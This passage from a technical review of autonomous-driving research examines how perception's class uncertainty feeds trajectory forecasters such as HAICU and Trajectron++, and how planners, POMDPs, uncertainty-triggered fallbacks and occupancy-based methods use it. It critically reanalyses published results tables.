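Ivanovic and colleagues built the third design in 2021 and called it HAICU, short for "heterogeneous-agent trajectory forecasting incorporating class uncertainty". It works in five steps:

1. For each road user, collect up to two seconds of positions, velocities and accelerations, at ten steps per second. Attach the class probabilities that perception reported at each step. With 11 classes, this makes 17 numbers per step.
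2. Link all road users that are within a set distance of each other.
3. Condense each road user's history into 32 numbers with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. A second recurrent network condenses the neighbours' histories, after adding the neighbours' numbers together.
4. Assign a probability to each of 25 possible patterns of behaviour. Nobody defines the patterns in advance, but they might correspond to turning, stopping or going straight on.
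5. For each pattern, forecast a velocity and its uncertainty at every future step, and add up the velocities to get positions.

In symbols, with ĉ for the class probabilities and z for the pattern of behaviour:

p(y | x, ĉ) = Σ_z p(z | x, ĉ) · p(y | x, z, ĉ)

This is also a mixture, so HAICU can keep a walking path and a cycling path separate. But its patterns are not classes, so when a planner receives two paths, the output doesn't indicate which one belongs to the cyclist.

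HAICU loses some information about neighbours. It adds up their class probabilities and caps each total at 1, so one neighbour that is certainly a pedestrian and ten of them both give a pedestrian value of 1. The summed positions and velocities still depend on the number of neighbours.

HAICU builds on Trajectron++ but removes the parts that need a definite class. Trajectron++ has separate network components for each class, and its links between road users depend on their classes. It also gives vehicles a motion model that stops them sliding sideways. HAICU uses the same weights for every road user and sets no limits on how they can turn, since limits that suit a car would be wrong for a pedestrian.

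### Recording an unsure perception system

Ivanovic and colleagues needed recordings with frequent class uncertainty to test HAICU. The Lyft Level 5 data lacked this, so they made PUP ("Perceptual Uncertainty in Prediction"), which has 1,637 ten-second scenes from the centre of a major city, about four and a half hours in all. Six of its 11 classes can move, four are static and one is "unknown". The class probabilities are the perception system's unsmoothed outputs, and they look strongly underconfident based on the earlier entropy calculation.

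PUP contains few pedestrians and bicycles, so it provides few examples for studying confusion between pedestrians and cyclists. Cars make up 81.9% of the objects, large vehicles 12.4%, pedestrians 4.4% and bicycles 0.8% (about 1,200 bicycles).

Forecasters that need one fixed class, such as Trajectron++, received the label that ranked first most often for that object. This probably makes their results look a little better than they should. If the count covered the object's whole track, it included labels from after the forecast, which a car on the road couldn't have used.

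### The main results

Ivanovic and colleagues trained the forecasters on 70% of the scenes and tested them on 15%. (They used the remaining 15% to decide when to stop training.) The training covered forecasts of two seconds, and the test extended them to three. The comparison included a version of HAICU that received one-hot input, meaning only the top label, and a version with one forecast per class, weighted by the class probabilities:

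| Forecaster, on PUP | Average error over 3 seconds | Error at 3 seconds | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.75 m | 1.52 m | 0.04 |
| Weighted forecasts per class | 0.84 m | 1.64 m | 0.18 |
| HAICU, one-hot input | 0.69 m | 1.41 m | −0.23 |
| HAICU, full distribution | 0.65 m | 1.35 m | −0.35 |

The first two measures use only each forecaster's most likely path. The last measure covers the whole forecast and is lower when the forecast gave more probability to the path the object took. HAICU's advantage of 0.39 over Trajectron++ means it gave the true path a probability density about 48% higher on average, since e^0.39 is 1.48. Its advantage of 0.12 over its one-hot version corresponds to a density about 13% higher.

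Full HAICU's lead over earlier methods was statistically significant for distance errors (P < 0.025) and for likelihood (P < 10⁻¹⁰). Against one-hot input, Ivanovic and colleagues report significance only for the average likelihood (P < 0.02). Each version had a standard error of 0.06, so the gap of 0.12 would not be significant if the two sets of results were independent. The test presumably compared the versions case by case. A version that received only the two most likely classes also did significantly better than the one-hot version.

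### Where the improvement came from

Full HAICU's average error was 10 centimetres lower than that of Trajectron++. With one-hot input instead of class probabilities, HAICU's error was already 6 centimetres lower, so the probabilities account for the other 4. Likelihood improved by 0.39, of which 0.27 came without the probabilities. Most of the gain therefore came from sharing one model across all classes, together with the simpler links and motion model that went with it.

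The results for each class make the contribution of the probabilities look weaker still:

| Average error over 3 seconds (m) | Trajectron++ | HAICU, one-hot | HAICU, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Large vehicle | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Bicycle | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Motorcycle | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Unknown | 1.44 | 1.16 | about 0.85 |

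The headline errors match the plain average of these six rows, which gives "unknown" objects a sixth of the weight although they are about 0.1% of the data. PUP contains about 200 of them in total, so the test scenes probably contained about 30. Without the "unknown" row, the averages are 0.62 metres for Trajectron++, 0.59 for one-hot HAICU and 0.61 for full HAICU. Weighting each class by its share of the dataset gives 0.59 for both versions of HAICU and 0.61 for Trajectron++.

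Negative log-likelihood follows the same pattern, averaging −0.33 for Trajectron++, −0.57 for one-hot HAICU and −0.55 for full HAICU over the five named classes. Sharing a model still clearly helps, but using the class probabilities gives no further improvement.

The improvement on "unknown" objects is also surprising, because perception gave almost all the probability to "unknown". Their mean entropy was 0.05, so their full distributions were already nearly one-hot. The probabilities of neighbouring objects may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance, since there were so few objects. Either way, PUP is weak evidence that using the full distribution makes forecasts more accurate.

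Pedestrian forecasts fared worst from the change. Trajectron++ had the lowest error for pedestrians, while one-hot HAICU was 8 centimetres worse and full HAICU 12 centimetres worse. Vehicles make up more than 94% of PUP, so a shared model may fit vehicles at the expense of pedestrians. De Almeida and colleagues note that neural forecasters can struggle with rare classes, which matters especially when those classes are vulnerable road users. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because bicycles are rarer than pedestrians in PUP and full HAICU had the lowest error for them.

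None of these figures separates correctly labelled objects from mislabelled ones. When the label is correct, the other class probabilities can add little and may make the forecasts worse. A benefit for the few mislabelled objects could easily disappear in an average over all objects.

### Why the weighted forecasts did badly

The mixture follows from the rules of probability, yet it came last of the four designs on PUP. Ivanovic and colleagues attribute this to training all the class forecasts together, as one mixture, on the same true path. If perception gives a real cyclist a probability of 0.5 for pedestrian and 0.4 for cyclist, training shifts the pedestrian forecast towards a cyclist's path. Over many such examples, the forecasts for different classes grow alike, and the mixture loses the variety it was meant to provide.

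Underconfident probabilities would make this worse, because nearly every object would then train several of the wrong forecasts. They also distort the final forecast, because the mixture uses them unadjusted as weights. HAICU instead takes the probabilities as inputs. If objects with a reported 76% for "car" nearly always turn out to move like cars, HAICU can learn during training to forecast accordingly. But this makes HAICU dependent on how one perception system assigns probabilities, so engineers who replaced or recalibrated that system might have to retrain the forecaster.

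A fairer test of the mixture would be to train each forecast only on objects whose true class is known, and apply the weights afterwards. This should be possible because PUP includes true classes, but Ivanovic and colleagues tested only the joint version.

The Lyft data fit this explanation. The weighted forecasts had an average error of 0.45 metres on Lyft, slightly lower than Trajectron++'s 0.47. Lyft's class distributions are nearly one-hot, so each object was used mostly to train the forecast for its own top label.

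For the same reason, the full distribution added almost nothing on Lyft, where the two versions of HAICU received nearly the same inputs. The average error was 0.43 metres with the full distribution and 0.44 with one-hot input, and the likelihoods were practically equal (−1.35 and −1.36). Both versions still beat Trajectron++, which supports the view that most of the improvement comes from the shared model.

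### Changing the class on purpose

Because the class probabilities are an input, engineers can change them by hand and see how the forecast changes. Ivanovic and colleagues call these forecasts counterfactual predictions. They tried this on a scene with a pedestrian, a stopped car that was starting to move, and two vehicles driving straight ahead.

Giving every class the same probability made HAICU's forecasts more spread out. Setting all four road users to "pedestrian" with certainty made HAICU forecast that each would move forward at a normal walking speed. The forecast for the real pedestrian hardly changed, while those for the vehicles changed greatly.

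This shows that HAICU uses the class, but also that it can rely too heavily on a wrong label. The vehicles' recorded motion was still that of vehicles, and something driving down a street is very unlikely to be a pedestrian. A good forecaster would treat the speed as evidence against the label. HAICU's forecasts followed the label instead, perhaps because its training data contained few objects that moved at a vehicle's speed but were labelled "pedestrian" with certainty. A confident mistake in perception could therefore still spoil its forecast.

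In another test, Ivanovic and colleagues gradually shifted one car's probabilities from mostly "car" to an even split, and the forecast gradually widened. This could be useful for objects whose top label keeps changing. A forecaster that receives only the label may jump to a different path at each change, while one that responds smoothly to the probabilities should barely change its forecast when they shift slightly. The test covered only one car, and average errors don't measure this kind of stability.

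Counterfactual input could also give a planner the separate forecast it needs for each possible class. The software could run HAICU once with "pedestrian" set to certain and once with "cyclist" set to certain, then weight the two forecasts. Each run takes little compute because the network has only 117,389 parameters. Nobody seems to have tested this, and forecasts for combinations that were rare in training would be unreliable.

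### Few successors

Forecasters that accept a class distribution remain rare. The closest thing to a replication is by Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, who trained HAICU and Trajectron++ on PUP again before testing them with a planner. (This Ivanovic is Andrei. Boris Ivanovic led the HAICU work, but the two papers do share an author, Rowan McAllister.) They took the best of five sampled paths for each object:

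| Result on PUP | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error over 3 seconds | 0.72 m | 0.63 m | 1.29 m |
| Average error over 8 seconds | 5.62 m | 5.00 m | 5.17 m |
| Calibration error, 3 seconds | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, 8 seconds | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The results support HAICU's lead at three seconds. At eight seconds the standard errors were nearly 0.4 metres, too large to tell whether HAICU predicted better than assuming that everything keeps its current velocity. Shah and colleagues write that HAICU was better calibrated on PUP, but by their own measure this was true only at eight seconds. They also left out the one-hot version, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the probabilities or the shared model caused the difference.

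HAICU was less accurate than Trajectron++ on nuPlan, a large public driving dataset that has no class probabilities. Its error over three seconds was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.33 metres for Trajectron++.

Most other work on uncertainty in forecasting concerns things other than an object's class. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) passes perception's uncertainty about an object's state, such as its position, to the forecaster, and gets better calibrated forecasts. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty in the forecaster's own output, both in the positions along each path and in the probabilities of the paths. *SHARP* (2026) tests a forecaster against tracking errors by deleting or scrambling the links between an object and its earlier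 positions, and reports that the forecaster still works well.

*BP-SGCN* instead replaces the usual class labels with groups that the software learns from behaviour. It argues that labels are costly to produce and can't capture differences within a class, such as between a hurried pedestrian and a strolling one. It reports better forecasts than existing methods on mixed traffic.

A shortage of data is a large part of the problem. In 2026, Shah and colleagues still described PUP as the only dataset with unfiltered class probabilities for each road user, but outsiders can't easily use it. In April 2026, Ivanovic and colleagues' public repository for HAICU contained only samples of the dataset and still listed the code and the full data as "Coming soon!"

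## What planners do with class uncertainty

A forecast for a possible cyclist affects how the car drives only if the planner uses it. A planner can average the harm of each path over the possible futures, reject paths whose collision risk is too high, compare acting now with observing again first, or slow down when an uncertainty score passes a threshold. A full class distribution could help with any of these, but researchers have rarely given one to a planner and measured how the car then drove.

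### Averaging over the forecasts

The earlier cost table gave one penalty for each action and class. With forecasts, the planner can work out the penalty from where the car and the object would be:

EC(τ) = Σ_c p_c · Σ_j w_cj · C(τ, y_cj, c)

Here τ is a path the car could take, y_cj is one of the paths an object of class c might follow, w_cj is the probability of that path if the class is c, and C is the resulting harm.

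In the earlier forecasting example, a car that would cross a newly detected object's line of travel at the 10-metre mark had a 30% chance of finding a cyclist in the way. If we use invented penalties of 100 for a collision and 3 for slowing down to let the cyclist pass, keeping speed has an expected penalty of 30, so the car should slow down for the possible cyclist even though the object is more likely to be a pedestrian. On a path that crosses at about 3 metres, the pedestrian would matter instead. The perception system can't determine in advance which class will matter, because that depends on the paths the planner is considering.

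*Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) describes a system that forecasts which parts of the road each class of road user will occupy, with separate layers for pedestrians and cyclists. The paper compares its planner in closed-loop simulation with a version that used forecast trajectories. The two versions used different forms of forecast, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the class information.

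### A limit on the chance of a collision

A planner can also reject every path whose collision probability is above a fixed limit. With a limit of 1%, the car in the example may cross at the 10-metre mark only if the probability of a cyclist is below 1%. Such a limit does not account for how serious the collision would be, so it is the same for a signpost as for a cyclist unless engineers set a separate limit for each class. It also allows a 0.9% risk even when the car could easily avoid it.

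Shah and colleagues built a planner of this kind to compare HAICU with Trajectron++. It plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. The forecaster supplies several patterns of behaviour for each nearby vehicle, and the planner prepares one path for each pattern. These paths share their first step and can then diverge, on the assumption that the car will soon see what the others are doing. The planner minimises the average cost over the patterns, weighted by their probabilities. This cost covers straying from the route, departing from the reference speed and changing speed abruptly. It doesn't include the harm of a collision, which a separate constraint handles:

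1. For each pattern and each future step, draw an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with probability p.
2. Enlarge the ellipse to allow for the size of both vehicles.
3. Keep the car's own centre outside the enlarged region.

The forecasts are bell curves in two dimensions, so the ellipse extends √(−2 ln(1 − p)) standard deviations from its centre. For p = 95%, that is about 2.4.

Shah and colleagues call this the smallest region that guarantees the limit, but a car outside it has a collision risk much lower than 5%. The other vehicle may be outside the ellipse but on the far side from the car. When the car is at the edge of the region, every position that would cause a collision lies beyond a straight line that touches the ellipse, and the other vehicle has a 0.7% chance of being beyond that line. The constraint is therefore about seven times as strict as its stated limit.

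Class probabilities have little direct influence on this planner. Suppose one pattern is a walking path and another is a cycling path. The first step must leave the car a way to avoid the cyclist whether the cycling pattern has a probability of 30% or 0.3%, because the probabilities affect only the cost. The collision formula also uses the same rectangle for every other road user. Class probabilities could therefore help only by changing the shape of the forecasts.

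### HAICU and Trajectron++ on nuPlan

In an open-loop test, the simulator returns the car to its recorded path at every step, so one bad decision can't lead to another. Shah and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on the full set of nuPlan challenge scenarios, with other road users that reacted to the car. They had trained both forecasters on PUP. A third forecaster assumed everything keeps its current velocity, with a small fixed uncertainty.

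| Closed-loop result | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, 3-second forecasts | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Overall score, 8-second forecasts | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Progress, 3 seconds | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Progress, 8 seconds | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision, 3 seconds | 0.89 s | 1.44 s | 0.71 s |
| Time to collision, 8 seconds | 1.19 s | 2.52 s | 1.69 s |

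Progress is how far the car travels compared with an expert driver. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if everything kept its current velocity, so a longer time is safer.

The overall scores have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06. If the results are independent, HAICU's lead of 0.24 over Trajectron++ at eight seconds is more than three times the standard error of the difference. Its leads over constant velocity, 0.02 and 0.07, could easily be due to chance.

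nuPlan supplies no class probabilities, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so HAICU had no class uncertainty to use while driving. They still credit the better driving to "well-calibrated uncertainty propagation", but at most the test could show a lasting benefit from training with class probabilities.

Shah and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate that benefit either. They write that the two forecasters differ only in the class input, but the original HAICU also has a different architecture, which accounted for most of its improvement on PUP. The comparison also lacked a one-hot version of HAICU to separate the two effects.

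Calibration doesn't explain HAICU's lead over Trajectron++. At eight seconds, both had a calibration error of 0.13 on nuPlan, and at three seconds HAICU's was slightly higher (0.19 against 0.17). HAICU's distance errors were also larger. The best of its five sampled paths was off by 5.70 metres on average over eight seconds, compared with 4.71 for Trajectron++.

HAICU's advantage was that it made narrower forecasts that still gave more probability to the true path. Its negative log-likelihood at eight seconds was 1.95, against 3.29 for Trajectron++, which means it gave the true path a probability density nearly four times as high on average. The entropies of the forecasts, 2.74 and 4.61, indicate how wide they were. For a circular bell curve with entropy H, the standard deviation is

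σ = √(e^H / 2πe)

which gives about 0.95 metres for HAICU and 2.4 metres for Trajectron++. With p = 95%, the ellipses would extend 2.3 and 5.9 metres from their centres, before allowing for the size of the vehicles. A traffic lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so Trajectron++'s regions would often have blocked the next lane as well. This may be why its car made so little progress at eight seconds. At three seconds, both standard deviations were about 0.2 metres, and the scores were closer.

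The result therefore supports the claim that planners that must stay out of whole regions drive better when forecasts are narrow and still cover what happens. It does not support a claim about classes. Shah and colleagues go further and conclude that likelihood and entropy predict driving performance better than distance errors do. That fits HAICU and Trajectron++, but not the third forecaster, constant velocity, which scored higher than Trajectron++ despite having by far the worst likelihood at eight seconds (1,720). Constant velocity also had the smallest distance errors.

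### Wider and narrower forecasts

Shah and colleagues also multiplied the forecasts' covariances by a factor α before passing the forecasts to the planner. An α of 4 doubles the width of each ellipse, and an α of 1/4 halves it.

| α | HAICU progress | HAICU time to collision | HAICU score | Trajectron++ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.70 | 2.27 s | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.68 | 2.35 s | 0.77 | 0.58 |
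| 1/2 | 0.62 | 2.27 s | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 3.19 s | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.83 s | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.83 s | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 2.37 s | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 2.04 s | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Narrowing HAICU's forecasts from α = 1 to α = 1/4 raised progress from 0.60 to 0.70 and cut the time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. This trade is expected because smaller forbidden regions let the car drive closer to others, but the times have standard errors of about 0.7 to 0.9 seconds, so the drop could be chance. Widening the forecasts also reduced the time to collision, when it should have increased it. The unscaled HAICU row doesn't match the main results at either horizon, so the study may have used different settings.

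HAICU's score was highest at α = 1/3, from which Shah and colleagues infer that its forecasts are too wide. The constraint may partly explain this result, because it is already stricter than its stated limit. With p = 95%, halving the covariances of accurate forecasts would still keep the risk from each vehicle at each step to about 4%.

They describe Trajectron++ as erratic, with no clear trend in any measure, although its score falls fairly steadily as the forecasts widen. If this study used eight-second forecasts, α = 1/4 would have cut Trajectron++'s standard deviation to about 1.2 metres, close to HAICU's. Trajectron++ still only scored 0.58, so width can't fully explain the results, and the positions of the forecasts probably matter too. In one scene, Trajectron++ missed a following vehicle's possible right turn, which HAICU forecast.

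### The value of a second look

So far the planner has treated its uncertainty as given, but a car can often reduce it by waiting or moving. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, accounts for this. *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Kochenderfer and Cosgun, 2017) explains the approach for a car at a junction. The planner keeps a "belief state", which gives a probability for every possible state of the world, and an object's class can be part of that state. The planner then looks for a rule that chooses an action for each belief so that the expected total result over time is as good as possible.

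The earlier penalty table shows the value of a second look. With probabilities of 0.50 for pedestrian, 0.45 for cyclist and 0.05 for street sign, the best action was to brake hard, at an expected penalty of 5.3. If the planner could learn the true class first, it would brake hard for a pedestrian or cyclist and keep its speed for a sign, which would lower the expected penalty by only 0.6, to 4.7.

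With the cyclist and sign probabilities swapped, the best action was to slow down, with an expected loss of 6.3. Knowing the class would reduce this to 2.3, so perfect information is worth 4.0, almost seven times its value before the swap, although the entropy is the same. A second look that correctly tells road users from signs nine times in ten would still be worth 2.3. The car should wait for that look if the delay adds less than 2.3 to the expected loss, which is likely at 80 metres and unlikely at 16.

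Solving such problems exactly is usually impractical. Ten objects with 19 possible classes each have about six trillion combinations of classes. The planner can't always treat the objects separately, because how an object looks depends on both its class and the angle of view, which ties every class to the robot's own uncertain position. Lemberg and Indelman (2025), in *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models*, use the fact that the classes become independent once the positions are fixed. The sum over all combinations then turns into a product of small sums:

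Σ_{c₁,…,c_N} Π_n f_n(c_n) = Π_n Σ_c f_n(c)

Here f_n(c) is the weight of class c for object n. Ten objects need 190 terms instead of six trillion. Other methods save time by dropping unlikely combinations, but Lemberg and Indelman point out that this makes the remaining belief overconfident and hides the risk if a dropped combination is the true one. They tested their method only in simulation. It also assumes that objects don't move, so it suits street signs better than cyclists.

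Driving researchers have mostly used POMDPs for kinds of uncertainty other than class. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, mentions hidden areas and the intentions of drivers and pedestrians. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) divides the uncertainties a planner faces into an object's position, its future movement and whether it exists. It doesn't list class separately, but it notes that uncertainty about movement depends heavily on the type of object.

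It is also unclear how much a full POMDP gains over a common shortcut called QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action and so never acts just to learn something. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) accepts this limitation because a car gathers information anyway as it moves towards its goal. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) found that, in a simulation of three quick lane changes, POMDP planning beat both an overconfident planner and a conservative one but sometimes only matched QMDP.

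### Slowing down at a threshold

The simplest approach is to reduce the uncertainty to one score and slow down or hand over control when the score is too high.

Besnier, Picard and Briot (2021), in *Learning Uncertainty for Safety-Oriented Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, designed such a trigger for Bayesian SegNet. A second network, the "observer", runs alongside the first and produces its own class distribution for each pixel. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

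D = Σ_c p_c · log(p_c / o_c)

Here p_c is the main network's probability for class c and o_c is the observer's. The score is zero if they are equal and grows with the difference between them. During training, the observer learns to match the main network where its predictions are reliable and to differ where they are not.

The method compares two full distributions but passes on only one number per pixel. Like entropy, that number doesn't identify the competing classes. The observer's distribution can't identify them either, because where the main network is unreliable, the observer may predict any other class, even an implausible one.

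On CamVid, Besnier and colleagues set each method's threshold so that 95% of the pixels it accepted had the right label, and compared how many of the correct pixels it accepted:

| Method | Ordinary images | Images with artificial glare |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 81.0% | 1.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 passes | 88.2% | 0.1% |
| Observer | 87.3% | 68.4% |

The observer ran about 20 times as fast as 50 dropout passes. Its result with glare came after training on glare, and that result fell to 46.7% when the training images contained random patches instead.

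The trigger would fire often. The observer accepted no more than three quarters of the pixels in 23% of the ordinary images, and in 77% with glare. A car that handed control to a person each time would be of little use. Besnier and colleagues proposed the fallback but did not test it in a car or a simulator.

Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, did use uncertainty to control a real vehicle, a student racing car on a track marked with cones. The classes were seven road layouts, from hard left through straight ahead to hard right. The classifier assigns belief to groups of classes, much like the Dempster-Shafer reports described earlier. It was right on 75.5% of 184 test images, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one.

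The speed controller used only the entropy:

| Entropy | Speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | As requested |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Stop |

These values must be in bits, because seven classes can't produce more than 1.95 nats. The maximum in bits is 2.81, so the car slows down only when the classifier spreads its probability almost evenly over all seven classes. An even split between straight ahead, hard left, hard right and medium left has an entropy of 2.0 bits, and the car would keep its full speed. Uncertainty between only pedestrian, cyclist and street sign could never reach these thresholds, since three classes have at most 1.58 bits.

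On a regular track, the controller slowed the car mostly in the tighter or more ambiguous sections, sometimes almost to a stop. With fallen or randomly placed cones, it slowed the car for long stretches. Manchingal and colleagues published speed traces but no lap times or counts of cars leaving the track, so the gain in safety is unknown.

Other studies have measured the drawbacks of using a fallback. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) tested one on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second driving plans. When the planner's uncertainty about its best path was too high, the software substituted one of 20 predefined paths. The share of plans without an at-fault collision rose from 98.4% to between 99.1% and 99.7%, depending on the uncertainty measure. But the progress score fell from 86.5 to between 8 and 13, and the overall score from 90.3 to between 63 and 66.

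A fallback can have smaller drawbacks than that. *SafetyNet* (2021) reports a fallback that replaced a learned plan when the plan broke a rule, for example by leaving the road or touching another vehicle's predicted path. In simulation, the fallback cut collisions by 95% and increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but checking the plan has an advantage over using a general uncertainty score because it ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect where the car is going.

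### Doubt that would change the plan

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) defines a perception error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, for instance by causing needless emergency braking or too little braking. A false alarm in the next lane may not affect that decision.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, apply the same test to uncertainty while the car is driving. Their system, SIGMA, can ask a large vision-language model in the cloud about objects the car doesn't recognise. Each request takes time, so SIGMA first estimates the expected planning gain:

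EPG = E[(J_base − J_resolved) / J_base]

J_base is the cost of the best plan when the car treats uncertain obstacles cautiously. J_resolved is the cost once their true positions are known, averaged over simulated possibilities. SIGMA sends the request only if the gain outweighs the request's cost and delay and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

In a similar calculation over classes for the two cases in the last example, learning the class would reduce the expected penalty by 11% in the first case (0.6 of 5.3) and by 63% in the second (4.0 of 6.3), so only the second would clearly justify a request.

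But SIGMA doesn't make that calculation. It reduces class uncertainty to a single threshold, flagging an object as possibly unknown if the detector's confidence is below 0.8. The simulated possibilities vary only the objects' positions. A constraint handles collisions, so the planning cost leaves out their harm, and the gain mostly measures how much needless caution the car could avoid. The gain would be a poor way to find out that an object labelled "street sign" might be a person.

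Chen and colleagues tested SIGMA in the CARLA simulator against a car that queried the cloud at fixed intervals. On a route with four unknown objects, SIGMA made two requests instead of four and finished in 22.4 seconds instead of 24.1. In 30 random runs with two unknown objects, its success rate was more than 6% higher. With one unknown object, the fixed schedule was slightly faster. The largest gain, a 26.2% shorter trip, came from a single scenario in which SIGMA overtook a slow vehicle and the fixed-interval car stayed behind it.

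The cloud model was trained on every type of object in the tests, including those unknown to the car, but a real service could encounter types its model was not trained on. The confidence threshold also caught only 61% of the unknown objects in the test images.

### The missing test

No published closed-loop test seems to vary only the class report. The closest is *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025), which trained agents in CARLA to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind two other vehicles. The agents received a small overhead segmentation map from which the researchers sometimes deleted vehicles. One agent also received a signal identifying the missing vehicles, and another did not.

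With a changing mix of correct and faulty maps, the informed agent drove faster, followed more closely and braked less often (57% of the time, against 70% for the uninformed agent). But it completed only 33% of its runs, compared with 58%. Grabowsky and colleagues emphasise that it adapted to the situation and generally finished faster. Its runs were shorter on average, but crashes also cut runs short. Even with the correct map, it completed 10 percentage points fewer runs than the uninformed agent.

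These results suggest that a learned planner may use accurate information badly, but they don't show that uncertainty reports are harmful. They seem to come from one trained agent of each kind, and reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between training runs. The uncertainty also concerned missing vehicles, not classes.

A direct test would keep the scenes, forecaster and planner the same and change only what perception reports: the top label, the label with its entropy, or the full distribution. *PEM* (2023) describes a general way to simulate perception errors, and engineers could use it to alter class, among other attributes. *EMPERROR* (2024) searches for plausible errors that push a planner towards unsafe paths, but it only adds, removes and shifts detected objects and doesn't make their class uncertain.

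The simulated probabilities would have to resemble those of a real perception system, including its calibration errors. Many of the scenes would also need to include an object whose class affects the best path, or all three reports would lead to nearly the same driving.

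## Whether a driving system needs to pass on object classes at all

The direct test just described still assumes that the planner needs an object's class in some form, which some engineers doubt. One alternative is to treat anything that occupies space as an obstacle and predict its motion from its past motion. Another is end-to-end driving, where uncertainty about an object's class can stay inside the network. There is a good case for both, although most systems built on them still produce class information somewhere.

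### Obstacles without names

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small boxes, called voxels, and estimates what fills each one. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSAOR*, describe the usual steps for cameras. One network extracts features from the images, a second step projects them into a three-dimensional grid, and another network refines the grid. An output layer then gives each voxel a probability for every class, usually including "free" for empty space. The chance that something is there is

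P(occupied) = 1 − p_free

Suppose a voxel has probabilities of 0.48 for pedestrian, 0.30 for street sign, 0.17 for cyclist and 0.05 for free. The probability that it is occupied is 0.95, split across the three object classes. If the car only has to avoid driving into things, it doesn't matter which of the three is right.

Occupancy also covers objects that fit no predefined class. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) gives irregular construction debris, overhanging plants and curved barriers as examples that fixed categories miss.

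Estimating movement doesn't have to depend on class either. In *SelfOccFlow*, Timoneda, Herb and colleagues (2026) trained a system to estimate occupancy and motion without human labels. It models the static and moving parts of a scene separately, and learns the motion by combining frames over time. Such a system could in principle follow a wheelchair or a cow without being trained to classify either, and in the Tempe crash it would have had no label changes to disrupt its forecast.

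Occupancy systems rarely drop object classes. *LEGO-Motion* (2025) describes even "class-agnostic" methods as estimating a class along with the motion. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) adds occupancy labels to the NAVSIM planning benchmark, with eight classes for occupied voxels, including pedestrian, bicycle, construction-zone sign and "generic object". Ordinary street signs have no class of their own and presumably count as background or generic objects.

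*UnsDrive* (2026), a driving system for mines, keeps the class distribution until just before planning. It estimates how visible each voxel is, as a number V between 0 and 1, and moves the rest of the probability to an "unknown" class:

p′_k = V · p_k,  p′_unknown = 1 − V

It then adds up the obstacle classes to get the chance that the vehicle can't pass. With V at 0.8, the voxel above would have 0.76 for obstacles, 0.20 for unknown and 0.04 for free. The total doesn't show whether an obstacle is a pedestrian or a sign.

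### Risk in place of class

A planner might not need to know an object's class if it knows how much danger the object poses. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built an overhead map that gives each cell a risk score instead of a label. An obstacle's score depends mainly on its height, counting only the lowest 2.2 metres. Static obstacles score between 0.2 and 0.7, and moving ones between 0.5 and 1.0. Road markings score 0.1, and areas hidden from view score 0.05. As an exception, the system still uses class to raise the scores of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

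Chen and colleagues gave this map to GenAD, an existing end-to-end planner, and compared it with other maps on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. They scored collisions in two common ways:

| Extra input to the planner | Collision rate, UniAD method | Collision rate, ST-P3 method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 0.17% |
| Risk map | 0.26% | 0.08% |
| Voxels with classes | 0.37% | 0.20% |
| Map of risk or no risk | 0.48% | 0.24% |
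| Random noise | 0.55% | 0.33% |

The map with only two values caused more collisions than no map at all, but this may be weaker evidence against class-free driving than it seems. Random noise did even more harm, so part of the problem may be that this planner performs badly with any uninformative input. Chen and colleagues made the two-value map by setting every risk to 1, so if the risks included road markings, a stop line would have looked the same as a wall.

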